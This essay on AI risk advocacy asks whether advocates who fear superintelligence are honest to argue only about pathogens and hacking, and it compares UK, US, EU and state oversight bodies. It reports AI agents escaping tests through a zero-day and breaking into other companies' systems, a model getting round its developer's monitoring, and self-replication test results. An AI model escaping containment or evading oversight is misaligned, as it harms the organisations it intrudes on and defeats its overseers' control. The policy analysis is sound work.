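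Hong and colleagues also argue from their own result that biosecurity policy "cannot be a static determination" based on current models and needs continuous testing of people who use AI in real laboratories. A legislature could require a new trial every two years and specify in advance what would follow from each result. Some duties would lapse if novices using the latest models did no better than novices using a search engine, and stronger safeguards would apply if they did much better. Advocates who agree to let duties lapse after a weak result are more credible when they call for stronger safeguards after a strong one.

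The trial would need enough participants to detect a meaningful effect. If about 6.6% of novices succeed without a model, as in 2025, a rough calculation suggests that detecting a doubling of the odds would take around 300 people in each group, four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. Easier tasks or a longer trial would reduce that number. If the trial were too small, both sides would claim at the review date that the result supported them.

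Stating the probability of a harm also helps. In an experiment by the psychologists Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, people used overnight forecasts to decide whether to salt a town's roads. Cutting false alarms slightly did little to make them follow the advice, but adding the probability of frost did, and their decisions improved. An official who has been told that the risk is "about 2% a year, and rising as models improve" knows in advance that a year without the harm is likely. Advocates should say that the figure for AI would be a judgement, unlike a weather forecast based on thousands of past nights.

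A warning should also keep its condition. Amodei's "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place" was lost because it came at the end of a long sentence. People might have kept repeating it for longer if he had said what evidence would show the guardrails working, such as a published count of blocked attempts or a test with the safeguards switched off.

Such warnings are duller, and message tests measure how compelling people find a sentence on first reading. A finding like "novices completed 21 of 22 steps more often" will never do as well as a bag of sugar held up on television. An advocate who needs a bill passed this session therefore has an incentive to choose the vivid warning and leave later witnesses to answer for it if the harm does not come.

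## Is it honest to leave out the stakes one worries about most?

An advocate who fears superintelligence but testifies only about pathogens may never say anything false. Her honesty also depends on what her listener concludes from her testimony and how much he relies on her to tell him what matters.

Suppose an advocate who worries most about AGI is talking to a legislator about a bill on testing AI models. If she tells him that engineered pandemics are her greatest fear, she is lying. If she says only that a model could help an amateur grow a pathogen, her statement is true but partial, like most arguments for most bills. But if he asks her what his state should prepare for, he wants advice. An answer that covers only pathogens could be true and still leave out a fact he would want to know, like a surveyor's report that mentions a leaking roof but not the sinking foundations.

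### The charge of lying

In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who ran the AI safety company Conjecture, accused much of their own field of dishonesty. They argued that hiding one's beliefs "in ways that predictably leads people to believe false things" is lying, whatever the intention. They criticised people who privately thought that AGI development should stop but publicly backed responsible scaling policies, in which companies promise to add safeguards as their models become more capable. These people considered a halt infeasible and feared losing influence if they asked for one.

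Leahy and Alfour's most concrete complaint was that people who kept quiet made those who spoke openly look more like a fringe. When they called for a halt, others repeatedly told them that most of the AI safety community disagreed.

One commenter replied that most people would call such silence misleading, or at most a lie by omission. He added that it is not dishonest to support a second-best policy. Someone who wants a $20-an-hour minimum wage can campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, as long as they don't misrepresent their preference elsewhere.

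The wage example is a good defence of modest proposals but a weaker one of silence about the danger. Legislators expect wage campaigners to want more than they ask for, so the lower figure misleads nobody. But a legislator who hears only about pathogens has no reason to suspect that the witness is more worried about something else.

*On Lies and Liars*, a follow-up essay by one of the pair, describes another objection. A critic pointed out that witnesses in court swear separately to tell "the whole truth", which suggested to him that leaving something out is not a lie. But the oath also shows that people demand the whole truth when they depend on a witness to decide something serious. A legislative hearing is a milder version of this, since members can ask follow-up questions, but only about dangers they have heard of.

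Leahy and Alfour also call this silence lying for personal gain, since it brings influence to the person who stays silent. That description doesn't fit someone who follows Campos's advice and stays quiet for fear of starting a race. But a person who doesn't tell an official about a danger because of what the official might do is trying to steer the official's decision, and shouldn't claim to be advising him.

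### Soares's case for speaking plainly

Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks silence also fails as a tactic. His *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (MIRI, 2025) describes a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern they raised was that future AI might help Iran work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that he worried about recursive self-improvement and superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years.

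In the comments on *A case for courage*, Soares gives examples of what he considers cowardly. In one, a speaker who thinks superintelligence is the pressing danger says everyone can agree it would be bad if AI helped terrorists make bioweapons. Soares says such remarks use up credibility, because the speaker may have to come back a year later and explain that everyone is going to die.

He also thinks listeners notice the mismatch. He had advised people who helped draft SB 1047 to be much more explicit about extinction. He argues that politicians saw the bill as an attempt to control an ordinary young industry. The modest request looked "fishy" because people who believed AI would kill everyone would hardly ask for annual reports.

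The evidence for this is thin. A friend of Soares who helped write SB 1047 drew the opposite lesson, that a slightly weaker bill might have become law. Soares concedes that the bill's failure fits both views. One commenter argued that a stricter bill would have been less likely to pass. Soares recalled that he had thought so too at the time, but had expected a franker bill to improve the public debate.

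His other evidence is the praise for his book on superintelligence. Of the seven national security professionals he approached, five praised it strongly and one gave qualified support. But most elected officials declined to comment, and some of those who praised the book in private would not do so in public. Praising a book also carries much less political risk than voting for a bill.

An organiser at PauseAI, a campaign group, said he had expected people who joined over other harms to come to worry about the risk of extinction. When a Facebook group of 80,000 people opposed to AI art shared his group's material, nobody responded. This is one person's account of one campaign, but it counts against the idea that concrete grievances are an easy way to bring people in.

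### Segerie's count

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie runs CeSIA, a French AI safety think tank that lobbies officials. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (Segerie, 2026), he reports that almost all the think tanks whose staff discuss existential risk freely with him are vague about it in public. He includes his own, which removed the page on risks from its website and now regrets it. He declares his conflict of interest and tells readers to discount his argument accordingly.

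Segerie's best example is a joint submission to an international consultation by about ten civil-society groups, most of which had signed a public call for "red lines" on AI. It named no specific risk, not even cyberattacks, because the drafters feared that an official who disagreed about one risk would dismiss the whole submission. CeSIA hesitated for two weeks, then declined to sign and sent its own submission naming the risks. Segerie calls the drafters thoughtful people who made a defensible bet.

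He also searched the 1,534 written submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI governance for particular words:

| Term | Submissions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 518 | 34% |
| Biorisk | 32 | 2% |
| Superintelligence | 15 | 1% |
| Artificial general intelligence | 15 | 1% |
| Takeover | 1 | Under 0.1% |

An exact search misses any submission that uses different words, such as "engineered pandemic" for "biorisk". A commenter used an AI model to read all the submissions and found 108, or 7%, that raised loss of control or something similar, including those from the African Union and South Korea's AI safety institute. Segerie then checked 64 submissions that his own tool had tagged as discussing AI that pursues its own goals. Only about nine described the danger in existential terms, such as extinction or human disempowerment. He added the 7% figure to the essay and kept his claim that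 fewer than 1% mention existential risk explicitly.

Even the corrected counts cannot show that anyone is hiding a belief. Segerie treats the low number as a sign of self-censorship, but a group that has never thought about superintelligence would also leave it out. His account of private conversations is better evidence, though it comes from one person who doesn't name the think tanks. The counts do show that a UN official who read every submission would have seen the word "cyber" hundreds of times and an explicit warning of extinction only rarely.

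### Officials who have never heard the reason

Segerie's practical objection to silence about these stakes is that it weakens enforcement. He argues that a law's effectiveness depends on the office that enforces it, and that officials who don't believe in a risk won't spend effort or political capital on it. He calls a recommendation without its reasons "brittle", because when it becomes inconvenient nobody in the office can explain why it should stay.

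Suppose one of the confidential summaries California receives under SB 53 mentions that a model found a way around its developer's monitoring. An official who has heard only about pathogens and fraud may file this as a software fault, since it involves neither, while one who has heard about loss of control would probably phone the company, even though both work under the same law.

Segerie fears that regulators will impose no meaningful penalties under the EU's AI Act, even on companies that plainly break it, and points to weak enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. This comparison partly undercuts him, because Brussels officials had heard about the harms of social media for years, so ignorance can't be the main reason they held back. He acknowledges another reason, that penalties can turn a company into an adversary when the regulator still needs information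 from it. Officials probably need to hear about a risk before they will enforce rules against it, but hearing about it is not enough.

Segerie's meetings give some support to the narrower point that officials don't move from one danger to another on their own. After Anthropic announced Mythos, ministers' advisers took cyberattacks more seriously, though some still asked whether it was hype. According to Segerie, their concern didn't extend to loss of control.

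### When a partial argument is enough

The harms cited in a partial argument are real, and a parent who wants chatbots to stop encouraging suicide is not harmed if another supporter of the same bill also fears superintelligence. Members of a coalition also don't need to share reasons for supporting a policy, an idea known as incompletely theorized agreement. Witnesses have only a few minutes to speak, and nobody expects them to list every belief they hold about AI.

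A listener may also need only the reasons that bear on the measure at hand. For example, a rule that companies selling synthetic DNA must screen their orders makes sense because somebody might order the parts of a virus, and it would make just as much sense if AGI were impossible. A witness who supports the rule can leave out AGI without withholding anything a legislator needs to judge it.

One way to test an omission is to ask whether the measure would still look sensible to someone who knew only the stated reasons. DNA screening would pass this test. A training compute threshold defended only by citing the risk of pathogens is harder to judge, because part of the case for it rests on uncertainty about future models, and leaving that out misleads legislators about the bill itself.

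Segerie accepts something close to this. He thinks bluntness is sometimes unnecessary in a first meeting, for instance when the recommendation doesn't depend on understanding catastrophic risk. That exception covers one meeting about one measure, and it is much harder to apply to an adviser who sees the same official every month for three years and whom the official trusts to say what is coming.

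### Fear as a business strategy

Some opponents of regulation are also suspicious. They accuse AI companies of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to serve itself, for example by supporting rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, made the AGI-stakes case about as openly as any executive has in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, a speech he published in October 2025 (Clark, 2025). He compared AI systems to creatures in a dark bedroom that turn out to be real when the light goes on. He wrote that he was "deeply afraid", that he could see a path to systems designing their successors, and that people in the field should be more honest about their feelings. He also urged the public to force companies to share data on jobs, child safety and mental health, and to publish details of misaligned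 systems.

The next day David Sacks replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). A week later Amodei rebutted the charge, and the investor Reid Hoffman defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

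The charge that Anthropic backs regulation to gain an advantage over smaller competitors is weak in the case of SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, because the law's heavier duties don't apply to smaller developers. But a large company can still benefit from a law that mostly requires what it already does, so the suspicion isn't absurd.

People who warn about concrete harms face the same accusation that Clark did, so his candour may not be what provoked it. The anonymous official who accused Anthropic of "fear tactics" was objecting to its warnings about hacking. JD Vance's complaint, quoted by Soares, that AI regulation would "entrench the tech incumbents" was not a response to talk of extinction. The accusation seems to depend more on who is speaking than on which danger they name. Anthropic sells AI, so opponents can always point to a commercial motive. An advocate who takes no money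 from the industry is in a better position, and if she has also stated her real worry, opponents have less to uncover.

### When a hidden backer came to light

A case from child safety shows what can happen when people learn that a campaign has concealed something. OpenAI's lobbyists opposed a California bill on children and chatbots, which Governor Newsom vetoed in October 2025. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that had co-sponsored the bill, then proposed a ballot measure, and OpenAI proposed a rival one. In January 2026 the two announced that they were merging their proposals, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot Measure*.

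The Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition asked child safety organisations across the country for support. Lawyers working for OpenAI had founded it, according to Futurism's *Open Secrets*. As of April 2026 OpenAI was its only funder and had pledged $10 million, according to Wikipedia's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition*. Neither the group's outreach nor its public materials disclosed this, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Pledged $10 Million in Secret Funding* reported. In an interview quoted in Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*, one non-profit leader described "a very grimy feeling" after the organisations found out. The leader called the emails "pretty misleading" but stopped short of calling them "outright lying".

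OpenAI's support for the ballot measure had been public since January, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Child Safety Group Back Compromise California Measure* (2026) shows. But the coalition's partners were angry because the coalition had approached them without saying it was OpenAI's.

Other critics objected to the measure itself. In March a coalition of advocates asked OpenAI to withdraw it, arguing that it limited families' ability to sue and was designed to protect the company (EPIC, 2026). In April Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, dismissed OpenAI's next child-safety proposal as an attempt to get good publicity (Fairplay's *Statement on OpenAI Child Safety Blueprint*, 2026). Golin cited recent public criticism of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, so the hidden funding alone doesn't explain his distrust.

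This case differs from that of an advocate who hides a fear of AGI, because OpenAI had a commercial interest that could conflict with the children's, whereas someone who fears extinction wants those children to survive. The advocate's partners might forgive her more easily, but they would still have to wonder what else she had left out and whether she would trade away their cause for a better deal on frontier models. There seems to be no equally well-documented case of partners discovering that a safety advocate had concealed a fear of AGI, so how much trust she would lose is a guess.

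Opponents can also easily discover what an advocate leaves out. Campos's argument for silence and Segerie's report of blurred messages are both on public websites, where an opponent's researcher can quickly find them. A critic of a bioweapons bill could read such passages aloud at a hearing, and an advocate testifying for the bill would have to explain herself to the people she hoped to persuade.

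She could avoid this with one sentence. Soares suggests telling a senator plainly what one believes, offering to explain the reasons if he is ever interested, and proposing to work together in the meantime wherever their interests overlap. She could then spend the rest of the meeting on pathogens. This doesn't help someone who stays silent for fear of starting a race, because the sentence reveals what he wants to keep quiet. But by Segerie's count, about 40 members of Congress had already discussed it in public by mid-2026.

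## What have harm-based institutions been able to do so far?

Advocates who cite the risks of bioweapons and hacking hope that their arguments will produce competent public bodies. Britain, the United States and the European Union each have an office that examines frontier models, and California and New York have told state agencies to collect reports from developers. These bodies differ in staff, budget, access to models before release, power to compel companies, and attention to loss of control. They all faced the same problem in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' computers.

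### Britain changed the name and kept the research

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It also gained a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, whose first subjects included AI-generated images of child abuse. The new remit was close to the list of dangers usually cited in the case for harm-based governance.

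The Institute's research on loss of control continued, though people worried about that risk had reason to fear it might not. In April 2025 its staff published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that test the skills a model would need to copy itself without help. The model would have to obtain money, computing power and its own weights, then install itself on a new machine and keep running there. Five leading models managed many of these steps, but the researchers concluded that none yet posed a credible threat of replicating itself. That July the Institute announced a fund of more than £15 million for research on making AI systems do what their developers intend. By December it was reporting that the best models' success rate on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025. The tests are simplified, so the 60% rate is not an estimate of the chance that a model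 could escape.

The Institute's funding also grew. It received £240 million from the government in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million, according to a Mint column, *The UK has already built the watchdog*. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, nearly two years' worth of that budget, citing resilience to "cyber, biological and emerging AI-enabled threats", as The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports. The same package included £130 million for cyber defence, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*.

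Ministers justified the new money by citing concrete harms, but they announced it after months of news about agents getting out of control during tests. Both probably helped, and the announcement doesn't show which mattered more.

The AI Security Institute's main weakness is that it cannot compel anyone. It is a directorate of the science department, according to its website, and no British law requires developers to give it access to their models. It tests the most powerful models before release with their developers' agreement, and a company that disliked its findings could legally stop sharing models.

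### Washington's centre has had three names

The American body began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's standards agency. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. Later that year it joined its British counterpart in testing Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. The tests covered biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development, which bears on whether a model could help build its successors.

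In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". He also told it to assess foreign rivals' models and oppose foreign regulation that it considered burdensome. AI development was not among the named risks. The word "demonstrable" makes it hard to include recursive self-improvement, which nobody can demonstrate until it is well under way. The subject remained in federal plans, however, since the AI Action Plan a month later gave the centre a supporting role in research on controlling AI systems.

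The centre did useful work within its narrower remit. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the centre's engineers had found security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which the company then fixed. The same month the centre published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It reported that agents built on them were far more likely to obey malicious instructions than agents built on American models. It also measured how often the models repeated Chinese government narratives, which has more to do with rivalry with China than with any of the named risks. In October 2026 Scale AI released DualChem, a benchmark it made with the centre to help agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

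The centre itself was struggling by then. *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press report in La Nación, describes a "tiny" division with a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. Anthropic alone spent nearly a thousand times the centre's annual budget on computation and infrastructure in one quarter of 2026. In April the centre's director lost his job within days of being hired, and his successor resigned after a few months. The centre also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

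The independence of the US AI testing centre is also in doubt. The White House planned to move three of the centre's senior officials into its own offices, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Two former officials said staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to an Associated Press account carried in November by PBS News, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). Some critics fear the centre will soften its findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring it more influence and money.

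The centre's tests may also no longer fit the systems they examine. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard way to test how safely agents behave in the real world. An evaluator who checks only whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake it made along the way. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked what government testing is for if the largest companies also hire their own evaluators. A public body with a right to see the models would add something, because the companies can limit or end the access of the evaluators they hire, but the centre has no such right.

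By October 2026 the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in line with Trump's order on terminology. The name is poor evidence of its work, since the centre is known for work on hacking, germs and chemistry.

In June the House science committee advanced a bill by Obernolte that would write the centre into law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Members of Congress from both parties have also launched a caucus that plans to assess the causes of AI incidents itself, as Lau and colleagues report.

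### Brussels can demand answers

The European Commission's AI Office has much stronger powers. It enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice published in July 2025 describes one way for developers to comply. The Code names four systemic risks that the largest developers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists AI systems that improve other AI systems as a possible source. The Commission also expects developers to address threats to fundamental rights, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

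Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrective steps and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, that would be $300 million, 300 times California's maximum for one violation. In extreme cases the Commission can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal or recall.

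The Commission used the first of these powers within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set covered security, independent evaluations, and how companies monitor models after release. The other covered copyright and training data. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that, according to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, the safety questions went to about ten companies with the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese firms, and the copyright questions went to about 20 companies.

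The requests were titled "Simple request for information", but Mondaq describes requests about general-purpose models as legally binding, and the AI Act allows fines for providers that ignore them. By contrast, a company may decline to answer a simple request about an AI system. If a provider's answers about a general-purpose model are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself.

Its capacity to do that is limited. The AI Office has about 125 staff, according to *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (The New Indian Express), and the unit that will use the new powers has 36, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Even if the unit did nothing else, it would have fewer than four people for each of the ten leading developers. The Commission was still building secure facilities for testing models in September, according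 to *EU-Kommission* (etailment, 2026). Its legal right to examine models is also of little use when another government blocks access to them. It waited months to test Mythos after the American export controls, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again.

The break-ins raised a harder legal question, because the agents escaped during tests and the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the act, argue that this leaves Europeans unprotected. The Commission replies that it can act from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. Joana Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports that legal experts doubt how far these powers extend. She also reports that Google had disclosed a similar incident,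 in which a Gemini model got into the systems of three companies.

The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", so the Commission could argue that it does not apply to an agent loose on another company's servers. That argument is uncertain because the phrase seems to describe trials that a developer deliberately runs outside the laboratory. A safer argument is that the developer failed to assess the risk properly. People familiar with the Commission's plans suggested this argument to Bloomberg, whose report Mint published as *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*.

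According to the same people, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in October and planned to open formal proceedings in December or January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) calls the case the rules' first enforcement test. By early December, the case had not led to a fine or a public finding.

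### What the states can see

California's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the response to wildfires and earthquakes, receives reports of critical safety incidents, and the attorney general seeks the fines (Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*). The office also receives confidential summaries of risk from internal use of models, but it has no right to test a model. Choosing an emergency agency fits the law's idea of a catastrophe, because such an agency knows how to respond to a poisoned water supply. It is less clear how it would respond to a model that had deceived its developer.

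The public cannot yet judge how well this works. SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, and the agency's first annual summary, which will be anonymized, is not due until 2027. New York's office has even less of a record because the RAISE Act is not yet in force.

Outsiders have already made some use of the published safety frameworks. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards against misaligned behaviour that the company's framework promised for models with High cyber ability. OpenAI denied this, saying that the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. The allegation does not prove a violation, but it shows that under a law about mass casualties, prosecutors could enforce a company's promise about control if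 the promise is clear.

### The same break-ins, seen from five offices

| Body | Staff | Budget | Models before release | Power to compel | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff | About £66 million a year, with £120 million more promised | Yes, if developers agree | None | Studies self-replication and alignment |
| US centre (CAISSI) | Small, with no permanent head | $10 million a year | Yes, if developers agree | None | Not among the risks named in 2025 |
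| EU AI Office | About 125, with 36 in the unit that uses the new powers | Part of the Commission's budget | Can demand access, but waited months for Mythos | Documents, evaluations, corrective steps and large fines | One of four named risks |
| California Office of Emergency Services | An emergency agency with many other duties | Part of the state's budget | No | Companies must report, and the attorney general can seek fines | Only if an incident meets the law's conditions |
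| New York's new office | Begins work under the act in 2027 | Paid for by large developers | No | Companies must report, and the state can seek fines | As in California |

OpenAI's agents got out of their test through a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker, and then attacked Hugging Face. The British institute could study such behaviour but had no right to see the company's records. The American centre kept a low profile on safety testing, according to the Associated Press, while the companies disclosed their own incidents.

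California's law may not have required a report. Nobody was hurt, so the duty to report depended mainly on whether the agents had used deception, and the company could argue that an agent that exploits a software flaw doesn't deceive anyone. Only the EU could demand an explanation, and it gained that power about three weeks after the attack.

The Commission, whose rules name loss of control, does better in this comparison, but partly because it had a statute, fines and a market that American companies want to sell to. With the same powers, the British institute's staff would probably have known better than anyone which questions to ask.

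### Did the harm-based mandate narrow the work or protect it?

Within four months of each other, Britain and the United States both dropped "Safety" from the names of their AI institutes and put weapons and hacking first. Afterwards the British institute expanded its research on loss of control and received more money, while the American centre lost directors and stopped publishing. Political support explains this difference better than the mandates, which were too similar to account for most of it. A Conservative government founded the British institute and a Labour one kept it, whereas Trump inherited the American one from Biden, whose AI order he had revoked on his first day back in office.

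The mandate may still have saved the American centre from closure. A body created under Biden to work on AI safety was an obvious target in early 2025, and the focus on chemical weapons gave Republicans a reason to keep it. Obernolte's bill is some evidence of this. But the mandate did not protect the centre's budget or independence, and it meant that tests of AI development were no longer a priority.

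National security arguments also have drawbacks. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a matter for executive discretion and secrecy, at the expense of privacy, consumer protection and civil rights. Nobody has explained publicly why the government's testing centre stopped publishing, so it would be wrong to blame its mandate. Still, a government that treats a model's hacking ability as a state secret has little reason to let its testers write about it.

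In Britain, the narrowing worked against people who campaign on present harms. The Institute dropped its work on bias, which AlgorithmWatch counts among the harms people already suffer, but kept its work on self-replication, which has not harmed anyone. Advocates who fear AGI could be pleased with this result, but rights campaigners who had supported the Institute for its work on discrimination would have lost their reason to do so.

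The EU's amendments to the AI Act also count against the idea that focusing on concrete harms is always safer. They postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, until December 2027 or later, while the act's powers over frontier models, including those on loss of control, began on schedule. The amendments did ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexual images, from 2 December 2026. Legislators moved quickly on abuse imagery, which almost nobody defends, but delayed rules on everyday discrimination that would have imposed costs on many ordinary businesses.

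## Have regulators built for one harm grown into larger jobs before?

The public bodies that examine AI models are too new to show whether a regulator with a narrow mandate can take on a larger one, but older regulators offer some evidence. American drug regulators and international nuclear inspectors both gained much wider powers after public failures, but the American agency that regulates industrial chemicals worked under nearly the same rules for forty years.

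### Drugs

Congress passed the Pure Food and Drugs Act in 1906, after Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* caused an outcry over conditions in meat-packing plants. The act banned adulterated and mislabelled food and drugs from interstate commerce. The Bureau of Chemistry, which later became the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), enforced it. Harvey Wiley, its chief chemist, expected offenders to change their practices once his staff had found violations by testing products and explained them (Junod, 2018, *Commemorating the 80th anniversary of the Passage of the 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act*).

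Companies did not have to show the bureau anything before they sold a drug, and the Supreme Court soon ruled that the act did not cover false claims about what a medicine could cure. Congress banned such claims in 1912, but only if the seller intended to defraud, so officials had to prove that he knew his product was worthless. *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years* (Meadows, 2006) describes the case of Banbar, a weed extract sold as a treatment for diabetes. The government showed the jury death certificates of diabetics who had taken it, but the jury still found for the seller.

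A bill to replace the act reached the Senate in 1933. FDA officials supported it with an exhibit of harmful products that were legal to sell, including a radium tonic and an eyelash dye that had permanently blinded a woman. The FDA's *Part II: 1938, Food, Drug, Cosmetic Act* says the bill stalled in Congress for five years.

In September 1937 a Tennessee company, S.E. Massengill, began shipping a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for bacterial infections. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous, and nobody had tested the mixture for toxicity because the law did not require it. The drug killed more than 100 people, many of them children. Nearly all of the FDA's 239 field inspectors and chemists searched for the remaining bottles (Ballentine, 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*). They read thousands of order slips and recovered all but about 6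 of the 240 gallons. They could seize the product only because the company had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol, and the company would have broken no law if the label had said "solution".

President Roosevelt signed the new act in June 1938, eight months after the deaths came to light. Manufacturers now had to show that a new drug was safe before selling it, and the FDA could inspect their factories. But if the FDA did not act on an application in time, the drug was approved automatically.

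The next large expansion came 24 years later, after thalidomide, a German sleeping pill, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Western Europe. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, kept it off the American market by repeatedly asking the manufacturer for better evidence of safety. Legislators had created the safety review in 1938 with poisoned medicine in mind, not birth defects, so this is good evidence that a review set up after one harm can catch another.

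Newspapers reported Kelsey's work in 1962, and Congress changed the law that October. Manufacturers now had to provide substantial evidence that a drug worked, and could not sell it until the FDA had explicitly approved it. Thalidomide was a poor argument for the first rule, since nobody disputed that it worked as a sedative. But Senator Estes Kefauver had spent years holding hearings on drug prices and the weak evidence behind many medicines, so reformers had proposals ready when the public started paying attention. According to an FDA chronology, the agency commissioned a review in 1966 of 4,000 drugs it had approved on safety alone.

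### Nuclear inspections

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, requires states without nuclear weapons to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). For two decades, inspectors mainly checked that the material at declared sites matched the government's records. They assessed each facility separately and did not look for secret sites elsewhere in the country.

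The nuclear inspectors had more authority than they used. Their agreements covered all nuclear material in peaceful activities, and negotiators had rejected a proposal to limit inspections to material that states reported. The agreements also allowed special inspections at other locations.

The Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Policy and the IAEA* (2002) points out that Iraq was outwardly in full compliance with its obligations until 1991. After Iraq lost the Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council gave inspectors sweeping powers in the country. One inspector later called these "dream conditions" for verification in an oral history published by PNNL, an American government laboratory. Iraqi officials still kept a team out of some sites that June, but inspectors eventually found equipment for enriching uranium, including huge magnet poles, according to the IAEA Bulletin (1992).

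The IAEA divides its later reforms into those that existing agreements already allowed, which came quickly, and those that needed new legal authority. By 1993 the agency's board of member governments had confirmed that inspectors could look for undeclared material. When inspectors found discrepancies in North Korea's records, they used satellite images from a member state to choose two undeclared sites and asked to visit them. North Korea refused, even though the inspectors had a clear legal right to go in, and the board referred the matter to the Security Council.

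The second set of reforms took longer. Governments were enthusiastic at first, but some later hesitated over the burdens, according to the Acronym Institute. In May 1997, six years after the discoveries in Iraq, the board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to more information and more places. States can choose whether to accept it (Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, *Additional Protocol Adopted*). By the end of 2024, 137 states had both a basic agreement and the protocol in force, while 47, including Iran, had only the agreement (Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*).

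### Industrial chemicals

Congress began debating the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1971 and passed it in 1976, after a long stalemate and a series of compromises, according to the EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances*. The act allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to restrict or ban chemicals that posed an "unreasonable risk". It let about 62,000 chemicals already on the market stay there without new testing.

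To make a company test a chemical, the EPA had to show that it might be dangerous or that there was substantial exposure to it, which was hard to do without data. Each testing rule could take 30 months. GAO's *Toxic Substances Control Act* (1994), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the EPA had reviewed about 1,200 of the existing chemicals, or 2%, and was reviewing about 100 more a year. At that rate, reviewing the more than 16,000 chemicals that the agency thought might be of concern would take about 160 years. In almost 18 years, it had issued rules to control only nine chemicals, including one that the act required it to control.

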